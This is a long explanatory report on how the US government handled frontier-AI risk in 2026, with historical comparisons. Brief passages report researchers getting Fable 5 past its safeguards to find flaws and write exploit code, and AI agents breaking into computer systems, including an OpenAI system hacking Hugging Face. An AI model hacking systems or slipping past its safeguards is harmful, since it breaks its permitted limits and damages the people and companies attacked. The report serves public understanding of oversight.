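Losing the Pentagon's orders would have cost Anthropic about 1% of its revenue, so by the buyer-leverage calculation used for chipmakers, it had little reason to give in. The designation put more revenue at risk by frightening other customers. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of even $2 billion would be 13 times the value of the Pentagon's orders.

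Some of this damage happened quickly. A partner switched from Claude to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, ending hopes of more than $100 million in sales. A financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried. The executives who gave these figures were asking a judge for help, so they had a reason to stress the harm.

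Anthropic's total revenue kept growing anyway, from an annual rate of $14 billion in February to $30 billion in April. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and the March injunction protected the company from part of the government's campaign. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still warned investors about the Pentagon in October. Anthropic also had reasons other than profit to refuse, since its founders had promised employees and customers a safety-minded company.

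The government can affect frontier AI much faster by restricting its use than by buying it. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline, Fortune (2026) reported. The restriction was temporary, but the Pentagon's purchasing power could hardly have affected these products at all.

The government also depended on Anthropic. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude, and in June the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government could use its legal power to hurt Anthropic, but it did not get the company to change its terms.

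### Will the government take over?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would take over the most advanced AI research by 2027 or 2028, in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. He reasoned that advanced AI would decide military competition and that companies could not protect their secrets from foreign spies. His argument has become stronger in one respect. Anthropic came close to conceding that some models are too dangerous to sell like ordinary software when it at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities.

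A government takeover of a frontier AI lab would face practical and legal obstacles. The Constitution requires fair payment for property the government takes. Press reports before Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so buying this one lab could cost about as much as Congress approves in annual discretionary spending. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Google's laboratory would be hard to separate from the rest of Google. A war or a catastrophe might lead Congress to accept the price, but the best researchers could still resign instead of working for the state.

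Gradual control is a more common forecast. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages before outright nationalisation:

1. The government learns what companies are doing, through reports, tests and security requirements.
2. It gains a say over who may use a model and when the company may release it.
3. It brings the labs into defence work, with secure facilities, classified projects and priority for chips and electricity.

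Several events could speed this up: a model with alarming new abilities, a major advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on the models, or a Chinese breakthrough. The article predicts that private ownership will survive under rules like those for defence contractors. In 2026 the government restricted one company's models and excluded it from military work without owning any of it, which fits this forecast well.

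One tool the government could use is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President make companies accept defence orders and fill them before others. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to share information, including safety test results. In February, Hegseth threatened to go further but did not. It is unclear whether the Act would let him rewrite a company's usage terms or demand a retrained model, because its main power is to give the government priority for things a firm already sells.

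State control may not keep growing smoothly. Courts can reject it, as Judge Lin did, and a new administration can reverse it. Officials who intervene without clear rules may also drive foreign customers to models that Washington cannot switch off, including Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download.

The government could also take shares in AI companies. It took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in return for grants it had already awarded, and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in stakes in the leading AI labs. Supporters argue that taxpayers would share in the profits of a technology their money helped to start. But 10% of Anthropic at those valuations would cost $150 billion to $200 billion, and the labs have no comparable grants to exchange for shares. The government would also profit from companies whose dangers it is supposed to control, and the Atomic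 Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. A passive stake like the one in Intel would give the government little control over the companies.

A different view is that AI resembles electricity more than a bomb. Every modern weapon depends on electricity, yet the government never put the whole electricity industry into a secret project. It buys power and ordinary parts from private firms and keeps secret only the last steps, such as the design of a bomber. Similarly, the Pentagon could buy general AI models and add its own classified data and software. AI's many civilian uses support this comparison.

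The comparison with electricity is weaker for a model that needs little extra work to find security flaws, because the general product is already close to a weapon. Thieves can also copy a model, but not a power station. Electricity also came under some government control. State commissions set the prices of many private utilities, and since 1933 the federal government has owned one of the country's largest power producers, the Tennessee Valley Authority.

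## How Washington has divided responsibility for frontier AI

The federal government buys too little frontier AI to control the companies as a customer, so its influence over their risks depends on agencies with legal duties and powers. It created a small centre in the Commerce Department to test the most advanced models, but the centre cannot delay a model's release or require changes to it.

In 2023 the Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute inside the standards agency NIST. The next year OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 but kept the testing. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change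 for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI's work depends on the labs' voluntary participation and the administration's support.

By October 2026 the US center for AI safety had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

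### The order of 2 June 2026

Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump was ready to sign an order on frontier AI in late May and had invited company executives to the ceremony, but abruptly postponed it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to worries about American competitiveness. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

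The signed text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a category called the "covered frontier model", meaning an AI model whose hacking abilities pass a certain threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had 60 days to set the threshold and develop a classified test for it, after consulting the White House and NIST. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies. Several other bodies also received duties:

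| Body | Main duty under the order | Power over an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decide which models are covered | None under the order |
| Treasury | Lead a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | None, since companies join voluntarily |
| CISA | Direct civilian agencies to improve their defences | None, since its directives bind only federal agencies |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advise on the threshold and the testing framework | None under the order, but it runs export controls |
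| Justice | Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | Can charge a company that commits a crime |

Suppose a lab wants to give a new model to some banks and hospitals on 1 May so they can find and fix their security flaws. It plans to launch the model publicly in June. The lab can ask officials whether the model is covered. If it is, the lab can let the government use it from 1 April and help officials choose which "trusted partners" get it next. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, and the order requires no further wait before the public launch.

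All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or other advance approval for AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees practical reasons to take part anyway, such as some influence over who the trusted partners are. But if the tests revealed something alarming, officials would need another law to make the lab delay release.

### Why cyber attacks came first

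The order responds to the danger from advanced models, which can find unknown security flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). The government's own computers are obvious targets, and the order directs the Pentagon and other agencies to make them more secure.

The government also already had agencies to deal with cyber attacks. The NSA protected its classified systems, and CISA its civilian ones. Hacking ability is fairly easy to measure too. A tester can give a model software with known flaws and count how many it finds and exploits. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is harder, because nobody can safely let a volunteer make one.

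The NSA's expertise is a good reason to let it judge these models, but it also benefits from the abilities it is judging, since it reportedly uses one of the models to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

The order leaves out most other dangers. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses. It also does not address models that act against their developers' wishes, or models that a lab uses only in-house. It does not mention CAISI, the one office with agreements to test the labs' models for a wider range of security threats.

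### Eighteen days offline

Ten days after signing the order, the Trump administration used a separate directive to stop two Anthropic models. The company had released both on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would cut off every customer because the directive took effect at once and it could not reliably check users' nationality.

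The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but officials did not publish any evidence contradicting Anthropic's account.

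They did not publish the letter either, so outsiders can only infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. American export rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain how the letter could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

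The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about Chinese customers, but a ban on all foreigners was new. Just Security describes the power as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and a few software flaws do not fit that description well. An export control is also an odd safeguard against hacking, because American criminals can misuse a model too, and Anthropic could have kept serving them if it had been able to check nationality.

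To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment, if it is right about the old safeguards, makes the shutdown harder to justify.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day. As conditions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could reimpose the controls if the company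 fell short or circumstances changed. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made some observers suspect that officials had singled Anthropic out.

### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline but did not release it. The order had classified the hacking test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a 4 August White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller labs complained about the secrecy.

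Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. A covered model must have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment that keeps detailed records of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single agency is responsible for the result.

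The framework applies only to closed models, which run on the company's computers. It excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Many researchers and small firms depend on open models, and the exclusion spares them a new restriction. But a review before release matters more for an open model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, while no government can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

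It makes sense to keep the hacking test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail, and a hostile state could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Neither risk explains why the public may not be told which officials conduct the review or how they choose trusted partners. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments.

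### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The commitment followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. In one of them, an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commitment therefore deals with a danger that the June order had left to the labs.

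Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether the models do what their developers intend. It must give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into systems. An independent outside auditor will assess whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's directors will read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

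Trump called the accord "morally binding". He proposed a committee of about ten people to watch over it and promised to name someone to oversee it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue a company for deceiving customers about its safety practices. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

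Outside audits can work when the company pays the auditor. Public companies in the United States pay their own auditors, but the companies must follow detailed accounting standards, and a board under federal supervision has inspected the audit firms since the 2000s. AI auditors have no comparable federal standards or inspectors.

### More control from the White House

In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as the White House's AI czar. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), his task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton can bring agencies together, as a lead agency does, but keeping the country ahead is a different task from preventing harm.

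Reuters, citing the news site The Information, also reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

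In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the President. The critics' fear is harder to dismiss because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped.

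### The four tests in December 2026

No federal statute requires a named agency to prevent the harms of frontier AI. The NSA and the Treasury have duties under an executive order, but those duties concern only cyber attacks, and any President can revoke the order.

The duty to assess a model and the power to stop it belong to different agencies. The NSA can decide that a model is dangerous enough to be covered, but it cannot delay the release. The Commerce Department can cut off foreign users, which in practice means cutting off everyone, but no law requires it to protect the public from AI.

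The government relies mostly on companies agreeing to share information. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the reporting requirement President Biden imposed in 2023. In June, officials learned from Amazon's researchers, not from their own inspection, about the bypass that alarmed them.

Payment for harm is the least settled of the four. Federal law does not require labs to insure against a disaster. Labs also have no shared pool like the reactor owners' and no government promise to cover large losses, so victims have to sue. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot use its system's autonomy as an excuse. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

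### Self-regulation or licensing by letter

These results support the view that firms own the risk by default. Under the accord, they design the controls, hire the auditors and read the reports. They also decide when to stop, as OpenAI did in late September when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its own progress.

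Conner, by contrast, calls the administration's arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. The strongest evidence is from June, when foreign nationals could not use Anthropic's two models for 18 days, until an agency had given the kind of approval that licensing requires. According to CyberScoop, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-5.6 suggests that an official request could have a similar effect without a letter. A lab would have good reason to take such a request seriously after seeing a rival lose two products.

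Conner is right about the power, but calling it a "system" overstates how organized it is. A rocket company knows what the FAA will examine and that the agency has 180 days to decide. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no deadline for an answer, and the letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Washington has something closer to an occasional veto over closed models, while the firms handle everything else. The veto also makes officials partly answerable for the models they let through. If someone now used Fable 5 to help attack a power grid, the Commerce Department would have trouble explaining why it had approved the model.

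### The argument over voluntary rules

Trump's first argument is competition with China, which he sees as a race with no second place. He has promised never to stifle a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He also argues that outsiders struggle to inspect such complex models. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. The government's grading of secure computers in the 1980s gives this argument some support, because products and threats changed faster than the grades.

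Some outside experts see merit in the approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks it balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. The text also acknowledges that Congress might later turn the promises into law.

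Critics mainly object that companies will set their own terms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, writes that the accord lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of the labs' race. A lab loses sales to its rivals if it delays a model, but much of the harm from releasing one too early may fall on people outside the lab.

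There is evidence that internal controls can fail in this way. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. An outside auditor might have caught the problem, but only if the company had given the auditor access and acted on the findings.

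The administration's conduct also weakens its case. On the day the Commerce Department lifted the June controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with self-policing. The lack of compulsory rules also did not protect companies from sudden intervention. In August, Senate Democrats called the administration's handling of AI "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to establish a fair and transparent process for it. At the time of the September accord, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Congress had not agreed on any.

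## Does the builder's identity explain who owns the risk?

Private inventors and companies created aircraft and medicines, and each now has one of the strictest safety regulators in the federal government. So private development does not by itself explain why frontier AI lacks a federal regulator.

### Aircraft: an industry that asked for rules

The US government tried to fund the first aeroplane. The War Department gave $50,000 to Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, but his machine fell into the Potomac River in December 1903. Nine days later Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers who had paid for their own experiments, flew in North Carolina. They sold the Army its first aeroplane in 1909. The first scheduled commercial flight followed in 1914, according to Kennedy's short history of air traffic control.

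Pilots needed no federal licence in those years, and no federal inspector checked their aircraft. More than 30 pilots died flying the mail for the Post Office between 1918 and 1927. Companies that hoped to carry passengers had a commercial reason to want rules, since few people would buy tickets if they thought flying was unsafe. The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* describes how these companies pressed the government for safety standards.

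Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation. The Coolidge Foundation considers this "not quite accurate", and Hoover himself had encouraged the demand for regulation. Lee (2012) explains in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926* that Hoover prompted the industry to work out its own solutions through trade associations, which would then carry them out with the government's help.

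A military disaster also contributed to the new law. In September 1925 a storm destroyed the Navy airship Shenandoah and killed 14 of its crew. President Coolidge then asked a board led by the banker Dwight Morrow to review aviation policy. Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* traces the law to the board's report, which Coolidge sent to Congress with his full support.

Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, 17 years after the Wrights' first sale to the Army. The act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, but also to promote air travel. The same mix of regulation and promotion later caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission.

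By the 1950s, the Civil Aeronautics Administration directed air traffic, the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules, and the armed services managed many of their own flights. On 30 June 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner left Los Angeles three minutes apart and collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The planes were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to watch for each other. A controller had information that both crews expected to reach the same area at the same time and altitude, but his job did not require him to warn them.

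Congress paid for more radar and controllers but did not reorganise the agencies until after military jets hit two airliners in April and May 1958, killing 61 people. On 23 August President Eisenhower signed a law that gave one new body, the Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration), control of civil and military air traffic and the power to write safety rules. The Grand Canyon collision therefore helped to combine powers that the government already had, three decades after the industry had asked for a regulator.

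### Medicines: review before sale

Americans had bought packaged medicines since colonial times, but Congress did not pass a general law on their safety until 1906. The law banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines, but it did not require companies to test new medicines before selling them. Chemists at the Department of Agriculture enforced it, and their office later became the FDA.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet industrial solvent that can destroy the kidneys. The company tested its "Elixir Sulfanilamide" for flavour, smell and appearance, but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

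FDA inspectors tracked down most of the supply and could seize it as mislabelled, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", they could not have seized it, even though it was poisonous. A bill to strengthen the law had been before Congress since 1933, and many medicine makers had fought it. Congress passed a version in June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency did not object within a set time, normally 60 days.

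Thalidomide showed the weakness of approval by silence. A German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with shortened limbs or other serious damage. In 1960, an American company applied to sell the drug, but the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed approval by repeatedly asking for better evidence until the danger became known. Meanwhile, the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States.

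In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Proof of efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had already wanted the requirement after holding hearings on drug prices and marketing, and the thalidomide scandal gave his bill the support it needed. In both 1938 and 1962, a disaster helped decide when Congress acted, but earlier campaigns had shaped much of what it required.

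### Eleven cases compared

The table adds aircraft and medicines to the nine earlier cases. The years run from the first working product or first sale until a federal body had both a legal duty to prevent the harm and some power to do so. Where no such body exists, the years run to 2026. Some cases have two entries because their dangers have different owners.

| Case | Funder | Builder | Main early buyer | First risk owner | Years without one | Who pays for harm |
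|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Army | Firms and universities under contract | Army | Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | 1 | Reactor owners and insurers; taxpayers at weapons sites |
| Computers and chips | Armed services and firms | Universities and firms | Armed services and NASA | None for private computers | 81 | Mostly users |
| Space launch | Armed services and NASA | Firms under contract | Armed services and NASA | Transportation Department, 1984 | 2, for private launches | Launch firms, then taxpayers up to a limit |
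| Internet | Pentagon and National Science Foundation | Universities and contractors | Research agencies | None for network security | 57 | Mostly users and website owners |
| Strong cryptography | Federal grants and IBM | Academics and IBM | Banks and federal agencies | NSA and FBI for hidden messages; none for exposed ones | 49, for exposed messages | Mostly users |
| Biotechnology | Federal grants, then investors | Academics, then firms | Patients and farmers | FDA for drugs; none for most private research | 0 for drugs; 50 for private research | Firms, if victims can prove the cause |
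| Consumer drones | Firms | Firms | Hobbyists | FAA for collisions; DHS and Justice, in part, for attacks | 0 for collisions; 5 for attacks | Pilots, if police find them |
| Social media | Investors | Firms | Advertisers | None for its effects as a whole | 22 | Users, unless they win in court |
| Frontier AI | Firms and investors | Firms | Businesses and consumers | None | 4, since ChatGPT | Victims, unless they win in court |
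| Aircraft | Inventors and investors | Inventors and firms | Army and Post Office | Commerce Department, 1926 | 17 | Airlines and insurers |
| Medicines | Firms | Firms | Patients | Department of Agriculture, 1906; FDA review from 1938 | More than 100 | Manufacturers; a tax-funded scheme for vaccines |

The builder column explains very little if read strictly, because firms and universities did most of the building even in the nuclear programme. The claim is more useful if "built by the state" means paid for by the state. Public money was important to the start of six technologies: nuclear, computers, launch, the internet, cryptography and biotechnology. Three of these (nuclear, launch and biotechnology) have an owner for at least their best-known physical dangers, as do three of the five started with private money (aircraft, medicines and drones). Cryptography had both kinds of funding,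 but counting it as private would only change the totals to three of five for public money and three of six for private.

The claim is better supported on how quickly risks got an owner. The three publicly funded technologies had one within two years, while aircraft took 17 years and medicines more than a century. But aircraft and medicines were both on sale before the federal government had many safety agencies. By the time Genentech made insulin and DJI sold quadcopters, agencies created for older products could take charge at once. That leaves nuclear technology and launch as evidence that public funding brings an owner quickly, and NASA refused to regulate private launches.

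### Where the rival explanations fail

In most of these cases, having a physical material to guard made it easier to assign ownership of the risk, since inspectors can count warheads, rockets and pills. But computers are physical too, and no agency took charge of the security of private ones. Companies without federal grants can use the machines that make DNA with few controls, even though an inspector could find those machines in laboratories. The NSA, meanwhile, had strong powers over the export of encryption software, which anyone could copy.

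This explanation works better if it is based on how people are harmed rather than on the material. All six technologies whose risks have an owner can directly kill or injure people through a physical object or substance, while the other five mostly do harm through information. But this version still doesn't account for some dangers within individual cases. For example, no general federal ban prevents a privately funded laboratory from making an unlisted germ more dangerous, even though an escape could kill many people.

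Visible deaths with a clear cause explain the medicine laws of 1938 and 1962 and the aviation law of 1958, but not the launch law of 1984, which Congress passed before any private launch had killed a member of the public, or the separate nuclear regulator created in 1974, before the Three Mile Island accident. Disasters more often led governments to strengthen or merge existing agencies than to create a technology's first agency. Disputes over the cause of a harm seem to delay action, as with social media and teenagers' mental health.

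Industry requests explain the aircraft and launch cases well, but medicine makers got stronger rules despite resisting them. Many DNA suppliers and Anthropic also want new laws, but neither had one by early December 2026. A request seems to help most when a company cannot easily sell its product without the government's involvement, as with early airlines and launch firms.

The FAA quickly took responsibility for drone collisions, and the FDA for engineered insulin, because they could act under existing law. Congress wrote the first aviation and nuclear laws for technologies that no agency regulated, so existing law cannot explain those. An old law can also fit a case badly, as with the seizure of the elixir over its name and the use of export controls against Anthropic's models.

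The First Amendment is an obstacle to creating an agency for social media, and it weakened the controls on encryption. But it was not the reason Congress left the risks of computers and the internet without an owner, because rules requiring companies to repair security flaws or check network routes would not have dictated what anyone said. The First Amendment also does not protect every statement about a product. For example, the government has policed medicine labels since 1906.

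The state's share of purchases is the weakest of these explanations. Government customers bought every integrated circuit in 1962, but no agency took charge of the risks to other people's computers. The government was a small customer for most medicines and consumer drones, yet both have strong regulators. Purchases affect how easily officials can make a supplier change a product, but they don't give officials a legal duty to protect the public.

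The last column of the table correlates more closely with the size of the possible bill than with who built the technology. Among these cases, Congress arranged in advance how to pay for reactor accidents, launch accidents and vaccine injuries, after companies said they needed protection from liability. The nuclear and launch industries grew out of government programmes, while private firms made most vaccines.

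### What eleven cases can prove

If someone picked six of the eleven cases at random, the chance of picking exactly the six with a physical danger would be one in 462. These odds are weak evidence for the injury explanation because it took its final form after the results were known. The cases are also hand-picked, famous American ones, and several required a judgement about what counts as an owner.

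The cases are also not independent. Congress created the FAA to regulate aircraft, and the agency later took on drones and launch licences. Similarly, the FDA was created to regulate food and medicines and later took on engineered drugs. One decision by Congress can therefore appear several times in the table.

The six explanations are also hard to separate with only eleven cases. If each is either present or absent in a case, there are 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, possible combinations, and at least 53 of them have no example. Physical danger and old law, for instance, usually appear together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

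A different choice of cases could also change the result. Americans began buying cars in the 1890s, but Congress did not set up national car safety regulation until 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 people a year. Adding cars would strengthen the evidence that physical injury eventually brings a regulator, but weaken the idea that visible deaths bring one quickly. Comparing countries would better test the builder explanation. The European Union's AI Act covers models from the same American companies, so who built the models cannot explain differences between European and American rules.

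The cases can therefore rule out a simple rule such as "the state regulates what it builds", because a few clear exceptions are enough to disprove it. They are much weaker evidence for any particular rule that might replace it.

### Leung's three phases

Leung's 2019 life-cycle model covers strategic general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy and also affect national security. The state wants growth, military leadership and less risk, firms want profit, and researchers want to do research. Research money, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern help or limit each of the three. For example, the law is a tool for the state but a constraint on firms and researchers.

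The model has three phases:

1. **Emergence and promise.** Government pays for most of the research because the results are too uncertain for investors.
2. **Commercialisation and proliferation.** Firms take over the funding and sell products, while military interest and fears of misuse grow.
3. **Consolidation and contestation.** A few firms dominate, and conflict with the state increases, typically after a well-known failure or misuse.

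Actors cooperate when their goals match and one has something another lacks. For example, the state needs firms' inventions, and firms want to sell them. Actors clash when their goals differ and one can obstruct the other, as when the state blocks an export.

Leung tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. It fitted aerospace worst, which she explained partly by the industry's need for the state as a customer. She also found that the state worried about security from the start when a technology had military origins, but only later in biotechnology. She thought it plausible that firms would face fewer legal limits if their technology had civilian origins. This is close to the claim that the builder's identity explains who owns the risk, but she considered her evidence "insufficient at this stage to test such hypotheses robustly". Medicines count against the idea, since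 they have civilian origins and very strict rules.

She predicted that the state would use export controls on AI, and it did so against Anthropic in June 2026. She also expected such controls to have limited effect on software. That may be true of models people can download, but the government had much more power over models that ran on Anthropic's own computers.

Leung predicted that AI firms would split between those that would work with the military and those that would not. She made this prediction after more than 4,000 Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google later let its contract lapse. Leung thought the willing firms would mostly be less visible ones, such as traditional defence contractors. But by the spring of 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Google had all agreed to classified work. Anthropic also wanted military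 customers and refused only two uses, so the firms split more over the terms of the work than over whether to do it.

The third prediction was that researchers would lose influence. Events mostly support this, since some OpenAI staff backed Anthropic's court case while their own company signed with the Pentagon. But Anthropic's refusal also reflected promises that its founders, several of them researchers, had made to employees. Researchers may have less influence as a profession but still have a good deal of it when they run the company.

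Leung was least accurate about the form control would take. She expected legislation to increasingly constrain AI firms, but by December 2026 the US government was relying mainly on executive orders, official letters and voluntary promises. Her warning that AI could be an exception to the historical pattern therefore still matters. Her model also describes how a state tries to control a technology, and a government can keep a technology from its rivals without protecting anyone at home.

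### Vermeer's four characteristics

In his 2024 comparison, Vermeer gives more weight to a technology's characteristics than to its age. He scores four technologies on security or safety risks, dual use, high barriers to competing in development, and physical assets that someone can control.

Nuclear technology has all four. The internet had military and civilian uses and physical equipment, but no obvious safety risks at the start, and its barriers fell over time. Encryption had risks and dual uses but low barriers and nothing physical to control. Genetic engineering had risks and physical assets, but low barriers and, in the period he considers, no dual use. (He treats biological weapons separately.)

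The internet's score matters most for the question of ownership. The internet had controllable equipment, as nuclear technology did, but nobody became responsible for its security. In Vermeer's comparison, controllable equipment does not seem to be enough to make someone responsible unless people widely accept the danger early. He describes the difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma, in which designers can easily change a young technology but cannot yet see its risks, and by the time the risks are clear, the technology is hard to change.

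Vermeer also stresses the importance of agreeing on what the danger is. He notes that many signatories of a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it. He thinks parts of the nuclear oversight system could suit AI if it proves very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. These parts include something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. He warns against relying on control of things like software and model weights, because encryption spread despite efforts to control it.

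Frontier AI does not fit into a single category. Training a leading model requires huge data centres, which are easier to monitor than code, but a model with public weights is more like encryption. An agency could therefore own the risks of training large models without controlling how those models later spread.

### Does every powerful technology end under state authority?

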